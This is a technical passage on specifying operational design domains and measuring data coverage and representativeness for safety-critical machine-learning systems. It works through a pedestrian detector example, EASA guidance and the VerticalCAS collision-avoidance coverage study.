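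*Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (2022) goes further and argues that any ODD specification in a complex, high-dimensional space is inherently approximate and incomplete, and sometimes contradicts itself. It proposes combining boundaries stated in words with example scenarios inside, outside and on the border of the domain. For the pedestrian detector, borderline examples might include a child on a scooter and someone pushing a bicycle. The developer would then have to decide whether to count them as pedestrians, which specifying the six parameters does not require.

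### Ranges, bins and impossible combinations

The developer might divide the six parameters as follows.

| Parameter | Bins | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Illumination | day (sun above the horizon), twilight (sun up to 6° below it), night with street lights, night without | 4 |
| Rain rate | dry, up to 2.5 mm/h, 2.5–10 mm/h | 3 |
| Sun in the camera's view | no, yes | 2 |
| Distance | 5–10, 10–20, 20–40, 40–80 m | 4 |
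| Share of the body hidden | under 10%, 10–40%, 40–80% | 3 |
| Movement | standing, walking along the road, crossing | 3 |

Multiplying the numbers gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 864 cells. Some are impossible because the sun can be in view only when it is above the horizon. Removing every cell that combines "sun in view: yes" with twilight or night eliminates 3 × 3 × 1 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 324 cells and leaves 540.

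If the developer forgot the constraint, a data set that filled every possible cell would score only 540 out of 864, or 62.5 per cent. The constraint depends on how the developer defines the bins. If "twilight" meant the hour around sunset, the sun could be in view for part of it, and the constraint would remove only the 216 night cells.

With a minimum of 20 examples per cell, full coverage takes at least 10,800 examples. An example is one pedestrian in one image, since a picture of three people at different distances belongs to three cells. Twenty frames from one second of video show the same person in nearly the same pose, so it is safer to count separate recordings than frames. The developer also needs images without pedestrians to measure false alarms. Distance, movement and the hidden share do not apply to these images, so they have a separate grid of 15 cells.

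Bin widths should follow what changes for the network. A person of height H at distance Z appears in the image with a height of about

f · H / Z pixels,

where f is the camera's focal length expressed in pixels. With f = 1,000, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall is 340 pixels high at 5 metres, 170 at 10, 85 at 20, 43 at 40 and 21 at 80. The pedestrian's height therefore halves within each of the four bins in the table. Four bins of equal width would be a poor choice, because the nearest would range from 340 pixels to 72 and the farthest only from 28 to 21.

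Consequences also matter when choosing boundaries. A car that travels at 50 km/h and brakes at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay needs about 21 metres to stop, so the boundary at 20 metres roughly separates pedestrians the car can still stop for from those it can only slow down for.

Performance can vary even within a sensible bin. On an unlit night, the detector might find nearly everyone at 45 metres, within reach of the headlights, and miss most people at 75 metres, which is in the same bin. If all twenty examples in the cell are at 45 metres, the cell counts as covered and the test results look good. The developer can check for this by splitting the bin and comparing the failure rates of the two halves. Suppose the detector misses 4 of 100 pedestrians in the nearer half and 18 of 100 in the farther half. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would arise less than one time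 in a hundred, so the developer should keep the split. Splitting all four distance bins in two would double the grid to 1,080 cells.

Some cells, such as those with rain above 10 mm/h, are possible but lie outside the ODD because the developer excluded them. EASA allows the network's ODD to be narrower than that of the system around it, and asks developers to specify how the system will monitor the ODD in operation. The car therefore has to recognise heavy rain and stop relying on the detector. EASA also suggests that a developer could stop refining the ODD once the model meets certain performance requirements. That is practical, but it lets a developer shrink the domain until only the easy cells remain. An assessor should ask whether the developer removed each cell before or after seeing the test results.

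Once the ranges are fixed, the developer can sort data points by where they fall relative to those ranges. The categories below follow EASA's definitions, with examples from the pedestrian detector.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD and in none of the special categories | A pedestrian at 15 m on a dry day |
| Edge case | Rare on one parameter | Rain at 9 mm/h |
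| Corner case | Rare on at least two parameters at once | Rain at 9 mm/h on an unlit night |
| Infeasible corner case | A corner case that is not part of the intended function, and so outside the ODD | A pedestrian at 80 m, almost 80% hidden, on an unlit night, if the developer rules this out |
| Outlier | Outside the range of at least one parameter | Rain at 15 mm/h |
| Inlier | Wrongly inside the ODD because of a data error | Rain of 0.5 inches an hour (12.7 mm/h), entered as 0.5 mm/h |
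| Novelty | Inside by the listed parameters, but outside if the developer had listed a missing one | A pedestrian on snow-covered ground, in a detector not designed for snow |

Inliers and novelties are the dangerous categories for a coverage claim because both count towards it. A novelty looks like an ordinary example in an ordinary cell, so counting cannot reveal the missing parameter, as with air temperature in the take-off example. Under DA-07, EASA relies on experts in the system and in machine learning to catch missing parameters by reviewing the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies.

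### Labelling every example

The developer now has to assign each example to a cell. Some labels do not require anyone to look at the image. The time and the car's position determine the height of the sun, a laser scanner can measure the distance, and a simulator can record every setting exactly. A rain gauge on the car is better than a weather station several kilometres away, which can miss a local shower. The developer usually needs a human annotator or another model to label movement and the hidden share of the body.

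Label errors do the most damage in cells that are nearly empty. Suppose a data set contains 10,000 pedestrians, none of whom appears in moderate rain on an unlit night. If the labeller wrongly assigns just 0.2 per cent of them to this condition, that produces 20 false entries. Were all 20 also to share the same distance, hidden share and movement, they would fill a cell that is in fact empty. In general, if N is the number of examples, n the number that truly meet a condition, s the share of these that the labeller finds and q the share of the others that it wrongly adds, then

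entries = s · n + q · (N − n).

With n = 100, s = 90 per cent and q = 2 per cent, the labeller reports 288 examples, of which 198 (69 per cent) are wrong, even though both error rates would look acceptable in a summary.

Errors also accumulate across parameters. If each of the six labels is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all six are right for only 74 per cent of examples (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74), and more than a quarter are counted in the wrong cell. Raising the accuracy of each label to 99 per cent reduces this share to 6 per cent.

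A single accuracy figure for the labeller is of little use. If 95 per cent of the examples are dry, a labeller that marks everything as dry is 95 per cent accurate but never finds rain. The developer needs two figures for every bin: precision, the share of examples given the bin's label that belong in it, and recall, the share of examples belonging in the bin that are given its label. Low precision is the greater danger for a coverage claim because it can make cells look covered when they are not. Low recall mostly creates apparent gaps, which cost money to investigate but do not make the system look better tested than it is.

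Vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, can label far more images than people can. The developer still has to measure their precision and recall on images from the same camera, because accuracy on clear internet photographs may not carry over to images taken through a wet windscreen at night. The models may also make the same errors as the detector, since a person who barely stands out from a dark background is hard for both networks to detect. If the labelling model misses that person, the example is not counted in the grid, and the cell where it belongs fills up with pedestrians who were easier to detect.

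To confirm a cell's coverage, a reviewer needs to check only the minimum number of examples by hand, which is 20 per cell or 10,800 for the whole grid. This does not validate the rest of the labels. If a cell contains 500 examples and a random sample of 20 are all correct, up to 14 per cent of the cell's labels could still be wrong at 95 per cent confidence (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). That error rate is acceptable for establishing that the cell isn't empty, but it could noticeably distort a failure rate calculated from all 500 examples.

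### Deriving the ODD from recorded data

Experts can usually set the range of one parameter but find it harder to write down how several depend on one another, especially when weather is involved. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* proposes to derive the ODD from recordings instead. Developers still choose the parameters, which have to be continuous quantities. Each distinct recorded condition then becomes an anchor point, and the method calculates how closely any new condition x resembles it:

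αᵢ(x) = exp(−dᵢ² / 2).

Here dᵢ is the distance from x to anchor i, measured in units of a width that the method sets from the spacing of neighbouring anchors. The affinities (degrees of membership) for all the anchors combine into

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x)),

and x belongs to the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold ζ.

A condition that lies 1 width from the first of two anchors and 1.5 widths from the second has affinities of 0.61 and 0.32. These combine to 1 − 0.39 × 0.68 ≈ 0.73, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the condition is inside. At 2 and 3 widths, the affinities are 0.14 and 0.01, which combine to about 0.14, so the condition is outside.

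The developer can also supply examples known to lie outside the ODD. If one scores above a set limit, which must be lower than ζ, the method narrows the curve that contributes most to the score and repeats this until every such example scores below the limit. The threshold ζ comes from held-out recordings and the maximum share of valid conditions that the method may wrongly exclude.

Unlike a convex hull, the resulting region can follow curved boundaries and leave out hollows. It does not depend on the order of the data. The paper proves that the region converges in volume under stated assumptions, and tests the method on synthetic data and an aviation system.

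If a developer derives the ODD from a set of recordings and then measures how well the same recordings cover it, the measurement is circular and the result is close to 100 per cent by construction. For example, if the test fleet never drove below freezing, the derived ODD would exclude those temperatures, whereas a grid written by experts would include them as empty cells that lower the coverage figure. Holding back some recordings from the same fleet does not help, because with an exclusion budget of 5 per cent, about 95 per cent of them will fall inside the derived region whatever the fleet has missed. The method also merges repeated recordings of the same condition before it draws the region, so the region doesn't show whether the fleet met a condition once or a thousand times.

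The circularity does no harm if the car uses the detector only inside the derived region. The developer then accepts a narrow domain and makes no claim about cold weather. Comparing the region with an ODD written by experts also shows where to collect more data, namely in any part of the experts' domain that the region leaves out. Neither use of the region can reveal a parameter that nobody recorded.

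### Splitting the ODD into small ones

Another way to keep the grid manageable is to start with a small part of the domain. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, divide an ODD into "micro-ODDs" and work through them one at a time. Their example is a simulated shunting locomotive that has to change tracks in a railway yard near Munich. They fixed the weather as sunny and clear and the time as between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. They then split the route into four sections, starting a new one wherever the track layout became more complex.

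They also replaced the open-ended list of possible obstacles with a cube. Its edge ranged from 0.5 metres, for the smallest object the system has to recognise, to 3 metres, roughly the size of a freight wagon. Eight scenario variants, each run without a cube and with each of six cube sizes, gave 56 tests.

The locomotive's software detects obstacles by grouping nearby points from a laser scanner. It reliably handled cubes smaller than 2 metres on its own track but failed on larger ones, because the default settings did not group their points into one object. Testing with only the smallest required object would have missed this fault. The locomotive also stopped for cubes on a neighbouring track, because its digital map used only 27 points for 1.5 kilometres of track and misplaced the curves. With no obstacle present, it drove past its destination because it had no function for stopping there.

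Schäfer and Cichon suggest that generic shapes could avoid the problem of completeness in discussions with licensing authorities. This is plausible for the locomotive, whose software checks whether something is in the way without classifying it. Generic shapes would not work for the pedestrian detector, which is trained to recognize people and should ignore a cube.

The subdivision itself does carry over. A first micro-ODD for the detector could consist of dry days without sun in the camera's view. Only distance, hidden share and movement would then vary, giving 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 cells, which the developer could fill with 720 examples. Fifteen micro-ODDs of this size make up the full grid of 540 cells, so the total work stays the same, but the developer gets an early result for a domain in which the car might already be allowed to operate. However, "100 per cent coverage" of the first micro-ODD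 is only 6.7 per cent coverage of the full ODD, so the figure means little unless the developer states which one it refers to.

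## Measuring how many combinations of conditions the data contain

Once every example is assigned to a cell, a developer can count how many cells the data fill. This works for the pedestrian detector's 540 cells, but larger grids stay mostly empty however much data the developer collects. For those grids, the developer can count combinations of fewer conditions, such as pairs, remove cells that seem not to matter, or measure distances between samples instead of using cells. Any of these methods can give a high coverage figure for data with serious gaps.

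### Full-grid coverage

Full-grid coverage counts combinations of all the parameters at once. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, define it for driving data with weights and constraints. Each parameter sorts an image into one of a few classes, and each class has a whole-number weight. The number of images a cell needs is the product of the weights of its classes. If n(c) is the number of images in cell c and w(c) the number it needs, then

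full-grid coverage = Σ min(n(c), w(c)) ÷ Σ w(c),

where both sums run over the cells that satisfy the constraints.

This formula counts images in partly filled cells, which the simpler formula used for the motorway example ignored. Each of the twelve motorway cells needed 20 images, so the six images of light rain at dusk and the nine of moderate rain at night did not count towards coverage. With this formula, they count as 15 of the 40 images those two cells need, and coverage rises from 50 to 56 per cent.

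Weights let a developer require more data where failures would be worse. For the pedestrian detector, unlit nights might have weight 3 and crossing pedestrians weight 4, with weight 1 for everything else. Multiplying the weights, a cell with both conditions needs 12 examples. But with 20 parameters and a weight of 2 for every class, each cell would need about a million images. Cheng and colleagues also allow the developer to add the weights or take the largest one instead.

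### Counting pairs and triples

k-projection coverage looks at only k parameters at a time, and does so for every possible choice of k parameters. The formula has the same form:

k-projection coverage = Σ min(n(v), w(v)) ÷ Σ w(v),

but v is now a combination of classes for k of the parameters. The sums run over every choice of k parameters and every combination of their classes that the constraints permit. An image counts towards v whatever its other parameters are. With k = 2 the measure is pairwise coverage, and when k equals the number of parameters it is full-grid coverage.

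A small example from Cheng and colleagues has six images and three parameters, each with classes 0, 1 and 2. Three images fall in cell (2, 0, 2), two in (1, 1, 1) and one in (0, 2, 0). Every class has weight 2, so each class of a single parameter requires two images. For each parameter, the three classes contain three, two and one images. Five of these count towards the required six, because the third image in a class is surplus, so single-parameter coverage is 83 per cent. Each pair of classes from different parameters requires four images (2 × 2). All six images count for each of the three pairs of parameters, which gives 18 of the required 108, or 17 per cent. Each full cell requires eight images (2 × 2 × 2), so full-grid coverage is 6 out of 216, or 2.8 per cent.

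The difference is far greater with more parameters. Cheng and colleagues consider 20 parameters with three classes each and weight 1 throughout, which gives 3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401 full combinations. There are 190 ways to choose two parameters, each with nine combinations, which makes 1,710 pairs. There are 1,140 ways to choose three, each with 27 combinations, which makes 30,780 triples. The paper gives this last figure as 10,260, which is an error.

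A single image contains 190 of the 1,710 pairs, so a small data set can have very high coverage. The table shows the expected coverage of 100 images if each class is equally likely and the parameters are independent.

| Parameters counted together | Combinations | Expected coverage with 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 100% |
| 2 | 1,710 | almost exactly 100% |
| 3 | 30,780 | 98% |
| 4 | 392,445 | 71% |
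| 5 | 3,767,472 | 34% |
| 20 | 3,486,784,401 | 0.000003% |

Recorded driving data would do worse than this because they contain far more dry afternoons than wet nights.

As with the full grid, the denominator must exclude impossible combinations. The pedestrian detector's six parameters form 149 pairs of bins, and removing the three that combine the sun in view with twilight or night leaves 146. With these constraints, computing the denominator for the full grid means counting every valid cell, a #P-hard problem for which no efficient general method is known. For pairs or triples, software only has to check whether each combination appears in at least one valid cell. Cheng and colleagues prove that this problem is in NP, an easier class, although it can still be slow to solve in the worst case.

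They also built a tool that proposes new test images. At each step it solves an optimisation problem to find the cell that would fill the most missing combinations, and a driving simulator produces an image of that cell. The resulting test set may not be the smallest possible, because the tool chooses one image at a time.

### Failures that need more than two conditions

Cheng and colleagues demonstrated the tool with six parameters. Weather had three classes, and the other five, including whether the lane curves and whether there is a car ahead, had two each. One constraint excludes driving in the second lane of a one-lane road, which leaves 72 valid cells. Starting from five images, the tool reached 100 per cent pairwise coverage by adding six more.

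Those eleven images fill at most 15 per cent of the valid cells. Weather, lane curvature and the presence of a car ahead have twelve combinations, so at least one combination must be missing. It could be a car ahead on a bend in the rain. The data would still include a car ahead in the rain, a car ahead on a bend and a bend in the rain, each in a different image.

The pedestrian detector gives a similar result. Illumination and distance have four bins each, so covering their pairs takes at least 16 examples. With the constraint on the sun, the smallest set that covers all 146 pairs has 17 examples. These fill 3 per cent of the 540 cells and miss at least 31 of the 48 combinations of illumination, rain and distance. Even the pairs they cover may occur only under easy conditions. For example, the one mostly hidden person on an unlit night might be 5 metres from the car, where the headlights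 make detection easy.

Pairwise coverage comes from combinatorial testing, a method developed for ordinary software. Testers construct a covering array, a small set of tests that contains every combination of values for any t parameters. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that this approach assumes most failures come from interactions between only a few factors. That assumption is plausible for a program with a fault in a branch that runs when two settings coincide, but it is less obviously true for a vision network, where darkness, rain, distance and partial concealment can each remove some of the contrast the detector needs. If the detector fails only when all four occur together, a data set that contains every combination of three conditions may still not include a failing case.

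Some evidence suggests that combinatorial selection is useful for neural networks. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, used it on handwritten digits to select test sets that stress models. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* applies the method to a model of the driving environment to find where a data set lacks images. Both papers address where to look for failures, but neither establishes that two conditions are enough to cause most of them.

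A combinatorial test set is also a poor basis for estimating an overall failure rate, because it can include rare conditions far more often than they occur in driving. In the set of 17 pedestrians, at least four must be on unlit nights, because unlit night has to be paired with each of the four distances. Unlit nights therefore make up at least 4 of the 17 tests, or about 24 per cent, even if they account for only 2 per cent of driving. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) raises this problem and compares two-, three- and four-way selection with random sampling for an object detector.

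### The VerticalCAS study

Removing cells is another way to make a grid manageable. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, try this on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. They require full coverage of the remaining cells, which is stricter than pairwise coverage. As with the take-off component, each cell is a box in the network's input space.

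The method has five steps. Developers first merge related parameters where they can, for example precipitation type and intensity. They then work out how the remaining parameters depend on one another, use those dependencies to exclude cells, divide the parameters into bins and compare the grid with the recorded data. With so few parameters in VerticalCAS, Stefani and colleagues skipped the merging step. They chose these bins:

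| Variable | Range | Original bins | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder's altitude relative to own aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine values | 9 | 1 |

The original bins give 55,296,000 cells. The study collapses the previous advisory into one bin because it describes the system's last output rather than the positions of the aircraft. It also collapses the intruder's vertical rate, because the intruder flew level in all the simulated encounters. Together, these changes reduce the grid by 99.7 per cent, to 192,000 cells.

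Two physical constraints then remove further cells. One excludes altitude differences too large to close in the time left. The study treats less than 100 feet of vertical separation as a near mid-air collision. With a level intruder and an own vertical rate of at most 3,200 feet a minute (53.3 feet a second), the largest altitude difference that still matters with t seconds left is

h_max(t) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 · t) feet.

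This is 633 feet at 10 seconds and reaches the full 1,500 feet at about 26 seconds. Judging from the printed totals, this constraint removes about a fifth of the cells. The other constraint excludes encounters where the aircraft are moving apart vertically, such as when the own aircraft is below the intruder and descending. It removes half of the remaining cells, leaving 76,416.

The data consist of 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations, which nobody had designed to achieve coverage.

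| Grid | Cells | Cells with data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three variables, no constraints | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
| Three variables, with constraints | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

The constraints exclude cells that the study considers irrelevant. Coverage fell because they removed 60 per cent of all cells but 69 per cent of the filled ones (4,454 of 6,455). The number of rows does not indicate coverage because a simulation records the same encounter repeatedly as it develops, and successive rows often fall in the same or a neighbouring cell.

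Coverage of the original grid is much lower still. The intruder always flew level, so each of the 6,455 filled cells corresponds to only one bin of the intruder's vertical rate and at most nine previous advisories. The data therefore fill between 6,455 and 58,095 of the 55,296,000 cells, or 0.01 to 0.1 per cent.

Coverage is much higher when each parameter is measured separately. In a companion paper, Stefani and colleagues divided three variables from the same simulations into 100 bins each, with somewhat different limits for altitude and time. The data filled all the time bins, about 90 per cent of the altitude bins and 64 per cent of the bins for the aircraft's own vertical rate. A developer who reported only these figures would hide that most combinations are missing.

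The method also lists the empty cells, 74,415 in this study, which the developer can turn into new simulation runs. This list is probably more useful than the coverage figure because it shows which combinations the developer has yet to simulate.

### Whether the smaller grid loses dangerous cases

Stefani and colleagues claim that "no safety-relevant combination is discarded" by their reduction. The claim does not hold for VerticalCAS in general, and one constraint fails even under the study's own assumptions.

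Collapsing the previous advisory is the most serious problem. VerticalCAS uses this variable to choose its next advisory, either to select which network to run or as an input to a network, depending on the implementation. If each of the nine values has its own network, a data set in which the previous advisory is always "clear of conflict" could fill all 76,416 cells and test only one of the nine networks. Stefani and colleagues explain that the variable prevents advisories from oscillating. An advisory that switches from climb to descend and back can cause a collision. The same research group's *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* keeps the previous advisory as a parameter when it derives an ODD for the same system.

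Real intruders also climb and descend. Suppose the own aircraft is 400 feet below an intruder and descending at 500 feet a minute, while the intruder is descending at 2,000. The study's constraint classifies the aircraft as moving apart because it ignores the intruder's vertical motion, but the gap is closing at 1,500 feet a minute and will disappear in 16 seconds. The altitude limit also ignores this motion. With 10 seconds left, it excludes any altitude difference above 633 feet, but if each aircraft moves towards the other's altitude at 3,200 feet a minute, the limit should be 1,167 feet. According to the study, the limit must use both aircraft's maximum rates when the intruder can manoeuvre.

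Even under the assumption of level flight, the rule about diverging aircraft can remove dangerous cells. An aircraft 50 feet below a level intruder and descending at 200 feet a minute will be only 67 feet below it five seconds later. This is a near mid-air collision by the study's 100-foot threshold, yet the rule removes the cell. The rule also assumes that the network won't make a harmless situation dangerous. If the aircraft is 400 feet below the intruder and descending, a faulty "climb" advisory could send it into the intruder's path. The tests that would reveal this fault are in the discarded cells.

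Without these assumptions, the grid keeps all five variables and both aircraft can manoeuvre. The altitude limit then removes only about 10 per cent of the original grid, leaving roughly 50 million cells. The five variables have only 19,280 pairs of bins, so pairwise coverage is feasible for the whole system. Covering the full grid is feasible only after the study has removed some of the system's behaviour. An assessor who receives a reduced grid should ask why the developer made each reduction and try to construct a dangerous encounter in the part that was removed.

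Statistical models of how parameters depend on one another do not solve this problem. As Stefani and colleagues note, such a model can show that some combinations are unlikely, but the data must still include them if the criterion requires every cell to be filled. The developer can use the probabilities to decide which gaps to fill first, or ask the certification authority to accept that some rare cells remain empty.

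### Measures based on distance

Distance-based measures use the positions of the samples directly, which avoids the hard edges of cells. They require numerical parameters, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. Unordered categories need separate treatment because there is no natural distance between, for example, a residential road and a shopping street.

Stefani and colleagues report that Hirschle and colleagues compared several of these measures for machine learning in aviation in 2024, including the convex hull and balls around samples, whose results are discussed earlier. Hirschle and colleagues also proposed a measure based on kernel density, which they found more promising.

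**Convex hull.** Coverage is the volume of the samples' convex hull divided by the volume of the ODD. With two parameters, four samples at the corners of the ODD give 100 per cent coverage even if nobody has tested the middle. With six parameters, 64 corner samples have the same effect. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* uses simulated states from the vertical collision avoidance system to demonstrate the problem. The experiment excluded every state with at most 300 feet of vertical separation and at most 8 seconds to closest approach. The convex hull of the remaining data still contained 54.7 per cent of held-out points from the excluded region, while the paper's own kernel method wrongly included 4.2 per cent of them. A coverage figure based on this hull would count more than half of the region as covered without any data there, although it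 is one of the most dangerous parts of the domain. When there are many parameters, it is also true that almost any new point lies outside the hull.

**Union of balls.** Each sample covers a ball of radius r, and coverage is the share of the ODD inside at least one ball. Adding the balls' volumes without subtracting overlaps or the parts outside the ODD can give a value above one. For example, twenty balls of radius 0.15 in a unit square have a combined area of 1.41, which would give 141 per cent. Even without this error, coverage depends on the radius. Filling the six-dimensional unit cube takes at least 17,000 balls of radius 0.15, or at least 266 of radius 0.3. A developer can therefore obtain almost any percentage by changing r, unless r is derived from how fast the network's error can change.

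**Nearest neighbours.** A point counts as covered if at least k samples lie within a chosen distance of it, so a single stray sample is not enough. Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues define coverage this way for continuous attributes, reasoning that a model can predict accurately only where it has enough similar training examples. They compute the uncovered regions exactly for a small number of attributes and use a randomised approximation for a larger number.

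The result depends on how the developer scales the parameters. A difference of 5 millimetres of rain an hour might matter more to a detector than 10 metres of distance, but scaling each parameter to a range of 0 to 1 ignores this. *Defining coverage of an operational domain using a modified nearest-neighbor metric* (Atamturktur, Egeberg and colleagues, 2015) weights each dimension by its influence on the model's output and penalises extrapolation beyond the tested settings. An earlier version, *Defining Coverage of a Domain Using a Modified Nearest-Neighbor Metric* (Egeberg, Atamturktur and Hemez, 2013), suggests shrinking the region around an experiment where the model's predictions change rapidly. Both papers demonstrate their measures on a simulation of how an aluminium alloy deforms. For a neural network, the developer would first have to measure how sensitive the output is to each parameter,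 and that sensitivity may differ in the regions that have no data.

Software defaults can also determine the result. DataEval's *Coverage*, a tool for finding images in poorly covered regions, requires 20 neighbours by default. Its adaptive setting chooses the radius so that 1 per cent of the observations count as uncovered. In a set of 1,000 images, it will flag about ten, however good the set is. Those ten may be a good place to start collecting more data, but the setting fixes the resulting "99 per cent coverage" in advance, so the figure doesn't measure how good the set is. The tool also flags only existing images, so it misses regions that have none.

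**Kernel density.** This measure places a smooth bump of width b on every sample and averages them:

density(x) = (1/N) · Σ K_b(x − xᵢ),

where N is the number of samples, xᵢ is the position of sample i and K_b is the bump. A point counts as covered if the density there exceeds a threshold. Unlike the hull, the measure reveals gaps between samples, and Hirschle and colleagues found that it could locate regions with low coverage. But because of the division by N, coverage can fall when the developer adds data. Suppose 10 of 1,000 examples are in moderate rain on unlit nights. Adding 9,000 examples from dry days leaves those ten in place but cuts the density around them by a factor of ten, perhaps to below the threshold. Using the sum in place of the average avoids this.

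*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* compares three of these measures on artificial domains whose true shape is known. Each measure was given 1,000 samples from inside the domain, then tested on how well it distinguished new points inside the domain from points outside it. A score of 1 means the measure ranked every inside point above every outside point.

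| Measure | Ring, two parameters | Two separate discs, two parameters | Constrained region, five parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0.901 | 0.482 | 0.632 |
| Five nearest neighbours | 0.991 | 0.984 | 0.854 |
| Kernel density | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.692 |

Kernel density performs best of the three methods when there are two parameters, but falls well behind nearest neighbours when there are five. The comparison may be unfair to kernel density, because the experiment used the kernel width that best fitted the training samples themselves, which favours kernels that are too narrow. Still, five parameters is a small number for an ODD, so the result is a reason to be cautious about the claim that kernel density scales well.

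A good ranking doesn't guarantee a meaningful percentage either. The same paper varied the width in its own kernel method on the five-parameter region, and the ranking score stayed between 0.825 and 0.909. At a fixed threshold, however, the overlap between the method's region and the true one (their shared volume divided by their combined volume) was at most 3 per cent at the default width and up to 59 per cent at a narrower one. The method therefore identifies which points are furthest from the data much more reliably than it measures how much of the domain the data cover.

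Repeated recordings distort these measures as well. In one test of the paper's method, the region drawn from data with duplicates had an overlap of 0.685 with the region drawn from duplicate-free data, and merging the duplicates raised the overlap to 0.936. For a nearest-neighbour measure with k = 20, twenty almost identical video frames are enough to make their surroundings count as covered. The developer should merge such frames before calculating any distance.

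### Choosing a measure

The number of cells matters more than the number of parameters, though the number of parameters is a useful first guide. The pedestrian detector has six parameters and 540 cells, while VerticalCAS has five parameters and 55 million cells. The limits below are rough judgements.

| Parameters | Suitable measure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Full grid, with a minimum number of examples per cell | Bins that are too wide |
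| 4–8 | Full grid if the developer can fill it, otherwise all triples and a full grid over the most hazardous parameters | Failures that need a combination outside the smaller grid |
| More than 8 | All pairs, and triples where there are enough data | Failures that need three or more conditions |
| 2–5, all numerical | Nearest neighbours or kernel density, to find gaps inside a grid | Results that depend on scaling, radius or width |
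| Thousands of raw pixel values | None of these | Distances and cells that say little about the content of the image |

To choose k, the developer can start from the number of examples available. If every parameter has b bins and every combination needs m examples, covering all combinations of k parameters takes at least m · bᵏ examples. With 20 parameters, three bins each and m = 20, triples need at least 540 examples and combinations of five need at least 4,860. These minimums are enough only if the set is carefully balanced. Some conditions are rare in recorded data, so triples are a more realistic target for a developer with 10,000 recorded examples, even though that exceeds the minimum for combinations of five.

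It is often better to vary k across conditions than to use a single value. For the pedestrian detector, hazard analysis might identify illumination, rain, distance and how much of the body is hidden as the conditions most likely to combine into a missed detection. All 144 combinations of these conditions (4 × 3 × 4 × 3) are possible. The developer could require 20 examples of each, or 2,880 in total, and require only pairwise coverage for the sun in the camera's view and the pedestrian's movement. The 2,880 examples are about a quarter of the 10,800 needed for the full grid, and unlike pairwise coverage, this approach requires examples of a mostly hidden pedestrian at 60 metres on a wet, unlit night.

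## Checking whether the data match expected operation

A complete data set can still give a misleading failure rate if its proportions differ from those in operation. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 per cent, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 per cent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the classifier's accuracy there would be 90.7 per cent. Either tester could have calculated this figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs, but would have needed to know the ratio.

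To check whether the data are representative, the developer needs a target distribution: how often each condition should occur. The developer then measures how far the data differ from it.

### Choosing the target distribution

Stefani and colleagues propose taking a target preferably from recordings of real operation, then from a representative simulation, then from a physically motivated assumption such as a uniform or normal distribution, and finally from expert knowledge or existing standards. If none of these is available, the developer marks the parameter as undefined. In every case the developer documents the source and the reasoning, as EASA expects.

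Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, suggest using public statistics from traffic surveys and weather archives for parameters such as road type and weather. But these often measure a different frequency from the one the developer needs. For the pedestrian detector, a weather archive might show rain in 10 per cent of hours. If half as many people walk in the rain, only about 5 per cent of encounters with pedestrians are in rain (0.05 ÷ 0.95). Counting by hours, kilometres or encounters gives three different targets, and a developer who picks one without saying so can change the result of every later test.

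The target is often the weakest part of the argument because good evidence for it requires operational data that a new system doesn't yet have. Fleet recordings reflect where and when the test drivers went. A developer can assume a distribution instead, but a close match then shows only that the data agree with the assumption. A developer can also choose the target after looking at the data, which makes a good match almost certain. An assessor should therefore ask when the developer fixed the target, as with cells removed from the ODD.

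### Three measures of mismatch

Suppose the developer divides a parameter into bins, and let pᵢ be the target share of bin i, qᵢ its share of the data and n the number of examples. The chi-squared statistic, the Kullback-Leibler divergence D and Cramér's V are then

χ² = n · Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ,

D = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

V = √(χ² / n).

The table applies them to 1,000 examples for the pedestrian detector, with an invented target for illumination.

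| Illumination | Target share | Expected | Found | Part of χ² | Part of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 60% | 600 | 700 | 16.7 | −0.092 |
| Twilight | 10% | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Night with street lights | 25% | 250 | 190 | 14.4 | 0.069 |
| Night without | 5% | 50 | 10 | 32.0 | 0.080 |
| Total | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 63.1 | 0.057 |

The chi-squared test checks whether chance alone could plausibly produce a mismatch this large. With four bins, the statistic exceeds 7.8 in only 5 per cent of random samples from the target. Here it is 63.1, so these data are almost certainly not a random sample from the target. V is √0.0631, or 0.25.

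EASA sets no thresholds for D or V. Stefani and colleagues propose the following, which they describe as engineering guidance.

| Rating | D | V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.05 | below 0.10 |
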